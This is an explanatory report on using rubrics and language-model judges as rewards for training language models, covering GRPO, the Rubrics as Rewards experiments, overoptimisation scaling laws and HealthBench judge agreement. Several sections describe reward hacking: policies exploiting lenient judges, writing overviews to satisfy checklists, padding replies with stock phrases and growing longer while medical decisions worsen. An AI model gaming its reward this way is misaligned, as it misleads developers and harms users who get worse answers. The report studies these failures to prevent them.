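# Using evaluation rubrics and LLM judges as reward signals for policy optimisation

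## How a rubric and a language-model judge become a training reward

Reinforcement learning with rubric rewards trains language models on tasks whose answers no program can check. A developer writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good response. During training, the model being trained, called the policy, generates responses, called rollouts. A second language model, the judge, grades each rollout against the rubric, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make responses with high grades more likely. The method became common in 2025 and 2026, as developers tried to extend the gains from reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming to open-ended work.

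Maths and coding allow a simpler reward. A maths problem with a known answer needs only a program that compares the policy's final answer with the correct one, and a coding problem needs a compiler and some test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero this way. The policy had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that rules could check it. Average accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models (neural networks that predict a quality score) in this training, because its researchers had seen policies exploit them in large runs. A rule that checks only the final answer leaves much less to exploit, because a confident tone or a longer explanation doesn't change the score.

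Exact checking needs a single right answer or a mechanical test that every right answer passes, and medical advice has neither. Two good replies to a patient with chest pain may share almost no sentences, and a reply can be accurate throughout but still fail because it doesn't tell the patient to call an ambulance until the second page. Essays are even harder to check because competent readers disagree about their quality. R1-Zero did poorly at writing and open-ended questions, which DeepSeek attributed to its narrow training. For the later model R1, DeepSeek used learned reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because it had found that longer training against them could go wrong.

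*The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of the field, defines the rubric as the standard and the judge as the model that applies it, whereas a reward model's standard is implicit in its parameters, where nobody can read or edit it. A judge can also grade the response as a whole without a rubric, which is called holistic judging. Judges have known biases with or without a rubric. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, writes that they prefer long responses and their own writing, and have difficulty grading answers to questions they could not answer themselves. A rubric narrows each question put to the judge, but the reward still depends on how well the judge answers, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes as a drawback of moving beyond checkable tasks. Developers often combine judges with program checks. The training system in *Thomson* (2026), for instance, uses program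 checks wherever an outcome is deterministic and judges for qualities such as completeness and style.

### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of prompts. For each prompt the policy writes several responses, with enough randomness in the choice of words that they differ. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, whose experiments gave the method its standard form, sampled 16 per prompt. The judge then reads the prompt, one response and one criterion, and returns a verdict $s_i$: 1 if the response meets criterion $i$, 0 if it does not. Each criterion carries a weight $w_i$, and the usual way to combine the verdicts is a weighted sum, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives for a prompt $x$ and response $y$ as

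$$R(x,y)=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\,s_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

A negative weight marks a fault, such as recommending a dangerous test without a reason. Only the positive weights enter the denominator, so a response that meets every positive criterion and has no faults scores 1. Suppose the positive weights total 2.0 and the fault has a weight of −0.5. A response that meets every positive criterion but has the fault scores 1.5/2.0 = 0.75. A response with the same fault and only 0.3 points from positive criteria would score (0.3 − 0.5)/2.0 = −0.1, but the clip raises this to 0, so further faults would not lower its score.

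There are other ways to compute the sum. Gunjal and colleagues phrase faults positively ("The response avoids misinformation") and give them positive weights, so a response earns points for avoiding faults even if it says almost nothing. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps the positive and negative totals separate and normalises each. The judge can also read the whole rubric at once and return a single overall score, which usually needs fewer calls but hides the contribution of each criterion. If the rubric has one criterion of weight 1 and a program replaces the judge, the weighted sum reduces to exact checking.

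The next part of the step turns scores into a direction for learning. Many researchers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for this, an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A raw score of 0.6 means little by itself, because it may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. An earlier algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), handled this by training a second network, often as large as the policy, to predict the reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average score of the group instead. For response $i$ in a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, the advantage is

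$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the response's reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

The update works on tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. For each token the algorithm takes the ratio $\rho$ between its probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that wrote the response. It then maximises the average of

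$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

The clip removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in one update. Standard GRPO also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. It measures this drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Every token of a response receives the same advantage, even if the judge found that the second paragraph was good and the fourth was missing a warning, because those findings have been combined into one number for the whole response.

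Dividing by the standard deviation has side effects. If all the responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *OR Else* (2026) notes that implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case. If the rewards differ only slightly, the division magnifies the difference. When four responses score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, the last gets an advantage of 1.73, although a gap of 0.02 may be only noise in the judge's scoring. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same bias for exact checking, where prompts that the policy nearly always or nearly never gets right receive inflated advantages. *Thomson* also points out that, with a language-model judge, part of the spread within a group reflects real differences between responses and part comes from the judge giving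 different scores on different runs.

### A worked example

A rubric for answering a patient who reports sudden chest pain might have three criteria: the response should tell the patient to call emergency services now (weight 1.0), ask about other warning signs, such as shortness of breath (0.7), and use plain language (0.3). Gunjal and colleagues gave these weights to criteria labelled essential, important and optional, respectively. The weights add up to 2.0, so a response that meets only the first two criteria receives a reward of 1.7/2.0 = 0.85.

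The policy's four responses have a mean reward of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.329, calculated by dividing by the number of responses. Some software divides by one fewer, which would shrink the advantages to about 0.99, 0.59, −0.33 and −1.25. The last two columns show the effect of one mistake, in which the judge accepts response D's remark that chest pain "can be serious" as an instruction to call emergency services.

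| Response | Criteria truly met | Reward | Advantage | Reward after the error | Advantage after the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all three | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| B | emergency call, warning signs | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| C | emergency call | 0.50 | −0.38 | 0.50 | −1.31 |
| D | plain language | 0.15 | −1.44 | 0.65 | −0.53 |

D now ranks above C. The judge graded C correctly both times, but C's advantage falls from −0.38 to −1.31 because the error raised the group's mean and narrowed its spread. Training now discourages C more than any other response, including D, even though C would have sent the patient to hospital and D would not.

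D stays below average in this group, but it would not in a weaker one. If A and B had earned only 0.85 and 0.50, the same mistake would have raised D's advantage from −1.41 to +0.17, and training would have made D's wording more common. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) reports that correcting one such award can also reverse the sign of an advantage in recorded training groups. Below, "false credit" means an award for a criterion that the judge marks as met although it is not.

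Fan and Yoon also tested how much a judge's verdict depends on the content a criterion requires. They took 1,000 rollouts that had received credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that satisfied it but leave the generic remarks. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap judge, still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When generic statements were deleted instead, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, so the required content did affect their verdicts, but much less than it should have. The first two figures would be inflated if GPT-5.5 left traces of the required content behind.

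### Comparing two responses, and judging by general principles

The judge in the example scores one response at a time against a list written for a single prompt. The method doesn't require either feature, and its best-known predecessor lacks both.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried to train a harmless assistant without human labels of harmful responses. They wrote 16 general principles. In the first phase, a model criticised and rewrote its own responses to provocative prompts using a randomly drawn principle, and the researchers trained a model on the rewrites. In the second phase, this trained model produced two responses to each prompt, and a feedback model chose the better one using another randomly drawn principle, such as which response a wise, ethical and polite person would more likely give. The researchers combined the resulting 182,831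 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture, and used its score as the reward. Human raters found the resulting assistants less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human feedback alone.

It is often easier for a judge to compare two responses than to score one, because a comparison doesn't require a fixed sense of what 7 out of 10 means. But the order of the responses can affect the judge's choice. For R1's helpfulness data, DeepSeek queried its judge four times about each pair, with the responses in random order, and averaged the results. GRPO also needs one number for each response, which comparisons don't directly provide. The preference model in *Constitutional AI* provides one by learning from pairs and then scoring single responses.

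*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a constitution and a rubric as the same kind of standard at different levels of generality. A constitution sets out what matters before anyone has seen the prompt, and a rubric does so afterwards. A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" applies to every prompt, but it doesn't specify that a particular patient should be told about shortness of breath. A rubric for that patient's prompt can include this requirement, but someone has to write a rubric for each of thousands of prompts, and whatever the writer leaves out goes unrewarded.

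Bai and colleagues found that models trained for too long became harsh with users, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts. The preference model presumably scored such phrases well.

### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Training maximises a score called a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the quality the developer wants. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy reward while the intended quality stalls or falls.

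Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies that the two rewards rank in opposite order. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, a robot that cleans the attic scores higher than one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the second. They proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of the two is constant. Nearly every proxy could therefore mislead in principle, so the practical question is whether training reaches the policies where it does. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore says a policy hacks the reward when it does worse on the true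 reward than the base policy from which optimisation started. That excludes a policy whose quality merely stalls, which this report also counts as reward hacking.

A rubric-based reward can go wrong because the judge errs, as in the worked example, or because the rubric rewards the wrong thing even when every verdict is correct. In a weighted sum, a response that omits the emergency call but meets the two lesser criteria earns (0.7 + 0.3)/2.0 = 0.5, the same as a response that contains only the call. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces a failure in medical training to this kind of trade-off. A small model, Qwen3-4B, raised its score from 26.6 to 32.1 on the detailed criteria of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. On a separate set of physician-written criteria that test whether the response gets the key decision right, its score fell from 54.1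 to 26.0, and its responses grew to four times their former length. A language model applied both sets of criteria, so the fall is not a clinical finding. The decline also did not extend to every domain. For dialogue and writing, two judges without access to the rubric preferred the trained model.

The standard way to measure such a gap predates rubric rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far one can optimise against an imperfect reward model before real quality drops. Collecting human ratings at every point would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and measured its quality along the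 way with the gold model, whose scores were not used to train the policy.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$, the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the initial one, and found that for reinforcement learning the curve follows

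$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The gold score peaks at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where it equals $\beta d^*$. The gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. In an invented example with $\alpha=1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 2.7 to 4.5 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses without changing the policy, the fitted curve is $d(\alpha-\beta d)$. The researchers chose that form using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

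Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data for the proxy also helped. Larger policies did not overoptimise more, which surprised the researchers. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance. It acted like early stopping, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. They attribute most of the decline in gold score to responses moving away from those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

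The formula also fits results from methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold score and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues' experimental design has been reused more widely than their formula. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to rubrics, with one judge supplying the reward (the training judge) and a panel of stronger models checking the result (the reference judge). The gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiment was correct by definition because it had produced every label, but a reference judge can be wrong. If it misses the same flaws as the training judge, the two scores rise together and the measured gap understates the hacking.

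## The Rubrics as Rewards experiments in medicine and science

Until 2025, developers mostly used prompt-specific rubrics to test finished models. In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, used them as the reward during training. They wanted to know whether a policy learns more when a judge scores responses against a rubric than when the same judge scores them on overall impression.

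### Writing a rubric from a reference answer

A language model wrote the rubrics because experts' time is expensive. For each question, it received a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria that a reader without medical or scientific training could check. For example, a criterion for a question about kidney stones is that the response identifies non-contrast helical CT as the most sensitive scan for stones in the ureter. If the criterion were only that the response recommends the right scan, the judge would have to know which scan is right.

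Each criterion also received one of four labels. Essential criteria cover facts or safety checks without which the response is invalid, Important ones cover reasoning and completeness, Optional ones cover style or extra depth, and Pitfall ones cover common mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively, and the first three weights are the ones in the chest-pain example.

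The model was instructed to word each pitfall criterion as a description of the fault itself, often in the form "Does not mention ...", and to give it a weight of −1 or −2. The training reward instead used positive wording and a positive weight. If a criterion kept its original wording by mistake, a response would earn 0.9 for leaving out something it should have mentioned. Scale AI's later study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, uses a formula that needs no rewording, because it awards the points when the judge finds the fault absent.

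The researchers built two datasets of about 20,000 prompts each. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, wrote the scientific ones. Both sets averaged 7.5 criteria per question, close to the minimum. Half of the medical questions concerned diagnosis. *ClinAlign* (2026), which trains medical models on clinicians' preferences, says the medical set consists mainly of exam-style questions. The Rubrics as Rewards instructions for writing rubrics include sample criteria such as stating that the final answer is (B). A program could have checked the final answer to such a question, but not the explanation.

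### Adding up verdicts or asking for one score

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of those verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric with its labels and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to a 0 to 1 range.

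Suppose the rubric on kidney stones has one criterion of each kind: the response should name the CT scan (1.0), explain that CT detects stones of all sizes (0.7), state its final answer clearly (0.3) and avoid recommending an X-ray instead (0.9). Under explicit aggregation, a response that chooses ultrasound but meets the other three criteria gets 1.9/2.9 = 0.66. A response that only tells the patient to see a doctor gets 0.9/2.9 = 0.31, because it doesn't recommend an X-ray. Under implicit aggregation, the judge could give both responses a score of 2.

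Implicit aggregation gives each rollout one of ten ratings, so some of the 16 rollouts for each prompt must tie. But it requires only 16 ratings per prompt, whereas explicit aggregation requires about 120 verdicts for a rubric of average length.

Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall, and Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as potentially brittle. Scale AI's article about the research concluded that for complex tasks it is better to trust a capable judge than a formula. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the researchers tried only one set of weights. That set counted avoiding a mistake for more than giving an important explanation, and the weighted sum may have lost to the judge's own weighting only because these weights were poor.

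### The main results

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, and GPT-4o-mini graded every rollout. They compared the rubric rewards with three alternatives:

- **Direct scoring:** the judge rates the response from 1 to 10 and sees only the prompt and the response.
- **Reference scoring:** the judge gives the same kind of rating, but compares the response with a reference answer.
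- **Generic rubric:** the judge applies four fixed criteria to every prompt, such as being concise and containing correct information, with equal weights.

Rubrics as Rewards tested the medical policies on HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. With implicit aggregation, the rubric reward beat direct scoring by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. The generic rubric did worse than the prompt-specific ones, and the researchers' explanation is that it missed what each prompt required.

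Both percentages are relative gains. In the paper's first version, the HealthBench gain was 28%, which Scale AI reports as a rise from 0.249 to 0.319, or seven points on a scale of 100. Direct scoring is also a weak baseline, because its judge had no access to the reference answer, while the model that wrote the rubrics did. Some of the 31% gain must come from the reference answer rather than the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues describe the gains over reference-based scoring, which also uses that answer, as small but consistent.

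The GPQA-Diamond result is smaller but easier to trust. A program extracts the chosen option from the response, and GPT-4o is used only when the program can't find one, so a policy can't raise its score by writing in a style that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. The researchers averaged ten runs for each model and shuffled the answer options.

### Where the rubric comes from

A second experiment separated the value of the reference from the value of the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 HealthBench prompts for testing and trained policies on 3,500 of the others. Physicians had already written rubrics for these prompts, so the team could compare them directly with model-written ones. All the rubric conditions used implicit aggregation.

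| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Direct scoring | 23.9% |
| Reference scoring | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points to direct scoring without a rubric. A rubric that a model wrote without a reference added 8.1 points, and one written with the reference added 12.0. The gains from the reference and the rubric therefore overlap, but each adds something the other doesn't. The rubric written with the reference beat direct scoring with the reference by 4.2 points, which is the fairest measure of what the rubric format contributed here.

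The paper says that even the weakest rubric variant "significantly surpasses" reference scoring, but the difference is 0.3 points and the table has no confidence intervals. If scores on individual prompts had a standard deviation of 25 points, an average over 1,000 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, before counting any variation between training runs. In the paper's first version, the researchers also varied which model wrote the rubrics without a reference answer. The policy trained with GPT-4o's rubrics scored 34.2%, but the one trained with Qwen-32B-Instruct's scored 31.1%, which is below reference scoring. Rubrics from the much smaller Qwen-7B-Instruct did slightly better, at 31.9%, so differences of this size are probably noise. Rubrics written without a reference answer therefore did about as well as reference scoring.

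The same caution applies to the 1.1-point lead of model-written rubrics over human-written ones, and Gunjal and colleagues sensibly call the two comparable. The result is still surprising, because physicians also wrote the test criteria, which should have favoured the policy trained on physicians' rubrics.

### One judge for training and testing

GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward during training and graded the HealthBench responses afterwards. If it gives credit too easily for some kinds of wording, the policy can learn that wording and score higher without giving better answers. In the deletion test described above, Fan and Yoon found that this judge often gives credit for content that has been removed. Scale AI later found that policies exploit this judge easily.

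The comparison with direct scoring partly controls for this, because the directly scored policy also trained against GPT-4o-mini and had the same chance to learn its preferences. But the judge rated whole responses during that policy's training, while on HealthBench it grades them against written criteria. A policy that trained on criteria may have learned how to get credit for them. Using a different judge for the final test would have helped settle this.

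Scale AI describes the method as particularly useful against reward hacking, but the researchers did not test this. They suggest that separate, readable criteria may be harder for policies to exploit than an opaque score. The paper's first version lists the lack of controlled tests of reward hacking among its limitations.

Rubrics as Rewards also claims that rubrics help small judge models most. The test used about 3,000 HealthBench prompts with answers that clinicians had approved. The model o3 wrote a worse version of each answer, for example by removing a safety warning or replacing specific advice with generalities, and people checked that the new version was worse. A judge succeeded if it gave the original answer a higher score. Rubrics raised the success rate for judges of every size, and small judges gained the most.

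This test shows that a rubric helps a judge notice when a good answer has been damaged. The judge's task in training is harder, because it has to rank 16 attempts by the same policy, none of which is a damaged copy of a good answer. The test may also favour rubrics because of how they were written. If the model wrote the criteria from the reference answer, they list what that answer contains, and the damaged version lacks some of it. This can't explain the whole effect, since rubrics written without a reference answer also beat direct scoring, though by less.

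Training with different judges gives more direct evidence, and it is less tidy.

| Training judge | Direct scoring | Rubric, implicit aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 22.0% | 26.7% |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 24.9% | 25.0% |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 25.4% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% |

Adding a rubric raised the policy's score by 4.7 points with the smallest judge and by 0.1 with the 14-billion-parameter judge. With a rubric, the smallest judge produced a better policy than either of the larger Qwen judges, which suggests that judge size was not the main influence. According to the paper's abstract, rubrics reduce the variation in performance across judge sizes. In this table, the gap between the best and worst policy is 2.9 points with rubrics and 3.4 without, which is weak support for a general claim.

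### Checklists for everyday instructions

A separate group published better support for the central idea the same month. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used lists of yes-or-no requirements, without reference answers, to train a model to follow ordinary users' instructions. For each of 130,000 instructions from real conversations, four small models wrote responses of varying quality, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, listed the ways such responses could fail. It then turned these into a checklist and gave each item an importance from 0 to 100.

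They trained the policy offline, sampling two responses to each instruction at the start instead of grading new ones as the policy learned. The judge scored each response on each item 25 times, and they averaged the scores. Where a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a word appears, they averaged the program's result with the judge's score. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and used direct preference optimization to train the policy to prefer the better response in each pair.

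Viswanathan and colleagues also trained a policy with the same judge and a nearly identical prompt, but no checklist. On InFoBench, a benchmark of detailed instructions, the original model scored 78.1. Training with the checklist raised this to 84.1, and training without it lowered it to 76.1. On IFEval, where programs check the constraints, the average score rose from 77.3 to 78.6 with the checklist and fell to 75.2 without it. Unlike the HealthBench results, the IFEval results don't depend on a language model's judgement. On AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, training with a conventional reward model worked much better than training with checklists.

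Early in the project, policies sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response, apparently because an overview could satisfy many of the checklist items. The researchers then added an item to every checklist, with an importance of 100, requiring the response to address the request directly. This exploit may have been easier to fix because the criteria were readable.

### Different verdicts with the same sum

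Even with better rubrics, explicit aggregation can also give the same reward to a response that meets only the Essential criterion and one that meets only the lesser criteria, as in the chest-pain example. GRPO then treats the two responses as equally good.

Researchers have tried several repairs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* considers grouping criteria and giving credit only if the response meets every criterion in the group. Another option is to replace each yes-or-no verdict with the judge's probability that the response meets the criterion, which should produce fewer ties. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that confident judges give probabilities close to 0 or 1, which are nearly the same as yes-or-no verdicts.

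Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replaced the sum altogether. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, borrows from the statistics of exams, where a correct answer to a hard question says more about a student than a correct answer to an easy one. It assumes that each response $i$ has a single underlying quality $z_i$, and that the probability of meeting criterion $j$ is

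$$P_{ij}=\Phi\big(a_j(z_i-b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination $a_j$ sets how sharply that chance rises with quality, and so how well the criterion separates good responses from poor ones. Given the verdicts $s_{ij}$, the reward is the most probable quality:

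$$\hat z_i=\arg\max_z\left[\sum_j \log\Big(P_j(z)^{s_{ij}}\,(1-P_j(z))^{1-s_{ij}}\Big)-\frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

Here $P_j(z)$ is the chance that a response of quality $z$ meets the criterion. The last term comes from assuming, before seeing any verdicts, that qualities follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$.

In an invented example, a rubric has two criteria worth equal points, both with $a=1$, and $\sigma=1$. A response of average quality meets the first criterion half of the time ($b=0$) and the second about 2% of the time ($b=2$). Under the weighted sum, a response that meets either one alone scores 0.5. Under Rubric Response Theory, meeting only the hard criterion gives a reward of 0.62 and meeting only the easier one gives 0.43. Failing the hard criterion lowers the reward only slightly because nearly every response fails it. Meeting an additional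 criterion always raises the reward.

A small network predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the text of the prompt and the criterion. After each training step, the researchers update the network with the verdicts on the current rollouts, because a criterion that was hard at first may become easy as the policy improves.

With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the method raised the average share of criteria met across four datasets to 75.1%, from 73.4% with ordinary GRPO. The gains were largest on criteria that the original model often missed, and the responses were shorter. The method made almost no difference on two other policies, scoring 0.2 points below ordinary GRPO on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 above it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Yazdani and colleagues trained each policy once per condition, so the 1.7-point gain could partly be luck.

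It is also unclear whether breaking ties produced the gain. Ties were most common on Gunjal and colleagues' science dataset, where 60.2% of rollout pairs received the same weighted sum, compared with 2.5% on a medical dataset. Yet when the researchers kept the network's predictions fixed during training, the method gained only 0.1 points on the science dataset and 2.4 on the medical one.

The method's practical benefit may be faster training. Judging was the slowest part of every training step the researchers timed. The estimates of difficulty and discrimination also indicate which criteria would be most informative for the current rollouts, so the judge can skip the rest. When the judge scored only half the criteria, average scores stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full rubric, and on two datasets each training step took about a quarter less time.

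Rubric Response Theory computes the reward without using the rubric's own weights. If few responses in a group advise the patient to call an ambulance, and those that do are no better in other ways, the method will treat this criterion as a weak indicator of overall quality and give it little influence, even if a physician labelled it Essential. Yazdani and colleagues restrict the method to rubrics whose criteria all reflect one shared quality, and a medical rubric in which caution conflicts with completeness may not meet that condition.

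They also tested how robust the method is to judge errors by altering verdicts and comparing the resulting advantages with the originals. The method was more robust than a simple count of criteria met when the errors fell on a fixed 30% of the criteria, but less robust in all 19 comparisons in which the judge was too lenient with longer responses.

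## How HealthBench measures whether a judge agrees with physicians

When a language model grades an experiment's results, the findings depend on the judge's fidelity, meaning how closely its verdicts match those of qualified people. OpenAI tested this for HealthBench, the medical benchmark it released in May 2025, which Gunjal and colleagues used in their experiments. Other researchers have since copied the test for their own rubrics.

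### Physicians write the criteria and check the judge

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Criteria carry positive or negative points, and OpenAI combines them into a score in much the same way as the usual training reward. However, *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a partial adaptation of the benchmark for Japan, explains that OpenAI clips only the average across conversations to the range from 0 to 1. A dangerous response can therefore score below zero and pull the average down.

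OpenAI's judge is GPT-4.1. It receives the conversation, the response and a single criterion, and returns a short explanation and a verdict of true or false. If a criterion has several requirements, the response must meet all of them, although it needn't include every example listed after "such as". If the criterion describes a fault, such as being verbose, "true" means the response has the fault.

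OpenAI checked the judge using 34 consensus criteria, which several physicians had agreed on. These criteria are general enough to apply across conversations, and cover matters such as emergency referrals and asking for missing context. Physicians decided whether sample responses met the criteria, and OpenAI compared their verdicts with the judge's in what it calls a meta-evaluation. The resulting dataset has 29,511 cases, each combining a conversation, a response and a criterion, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). Most cases have verdicts from two physicians, and some have as many as five. In all, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts.

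GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on 3,000 cases and reports 0.707. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google. It also reports 0.672 for the physicians, each compared with the others who graded the same case. Both judges agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other.

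The physicians' agreement with one another is a realistic target for a judge, but it isn't a strict upper limit. If each physician independently gives the wrong verdict 15% of the time, two physicians agree in $0.85^2+0.15^2=74.5\%$ of cases, whereas a judge that made no errors would agree with each of them in 85%. A score above the physicians' doesn't prove that the judge is better than a physician either, because a judge can also raise its agreement by repeating mistakes that physicians commonly make. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets a modest standard that fits this uncertainty. It accepts a judge if its macro-F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' own scores, or if its confidence interval includes their average.

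Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of HealthBench's cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variance in verdicts and the criterion 15.8%, which left 81.8% to the particular case. Differences in strictness between physicians therefore explain little of the disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of a disagreement, but genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Clearer conversations might raise agreement slightly, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation.

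The meta-evaluation has two gaps that matter for training. It covers 34 general criteria, while most criteria in HealthBench are specific to one conversation. It also doesn't test whether the criteria are right. Hisada and colleagues had physicians review 79 conversations and found a rubric that gave 7 points for suggesting that a patient split or skip antidepressant doses, but deducted 10 for recommending such a change without first consulting a psychiatrist. Another rubric deducted 8 points for telling the user what to do when emergency services arrive. A judge that agrees with physicians about whether a response meets these criteria could still produce a bad reward.

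### What the measures of agreement hide

**Percentage agreement** is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the physician match. It can be high even if the judge doesn't distinguish good responses from bad ones, because HealthBench's data are unbalanced. Physicians marked 77.0% of criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would match 77.0% of their verdicts. Two physicians matched each other only slightly more often, about 78% of the time.

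**Cohen's kappa** corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their overall rates of "met" but gave verdicts at random. In the example, $p_e=0.8\times1+0.2\times0=0.8$, so kappa is 0. But kappa depends heavily on how common each verdict is, and *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) notes that it can be low despite high raw agreement when most criteria are met. The rates for HealthBench's physicians imply a kappa of only about 0.38. The physicians in the Japanese study agreed slightly less often (75.6%) but had a higher kappa of 0.512, because their verdicts split almost evenly between "met" and "not met".

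**Macro-F1** gives the two verdicts equal importance. For each verdict $c$, met or not met, the score is

$$F1_c=\frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c+FP_c+FN_c}$$

where $TP_c$ counts the cases in which the judge correctly gives verdict $c$, $FP_c$ those in which it gives $c$ wrongly, and $FN_c$ those in which it should have given $c$ but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The judge in the example gets $160/180=0.89$ for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is about 0.44. This exposes the judge's failure to reject anything, but macro-F1 doesn't show the direction of errors in general. A judge that is too generous can have the same score as one that is too strict.

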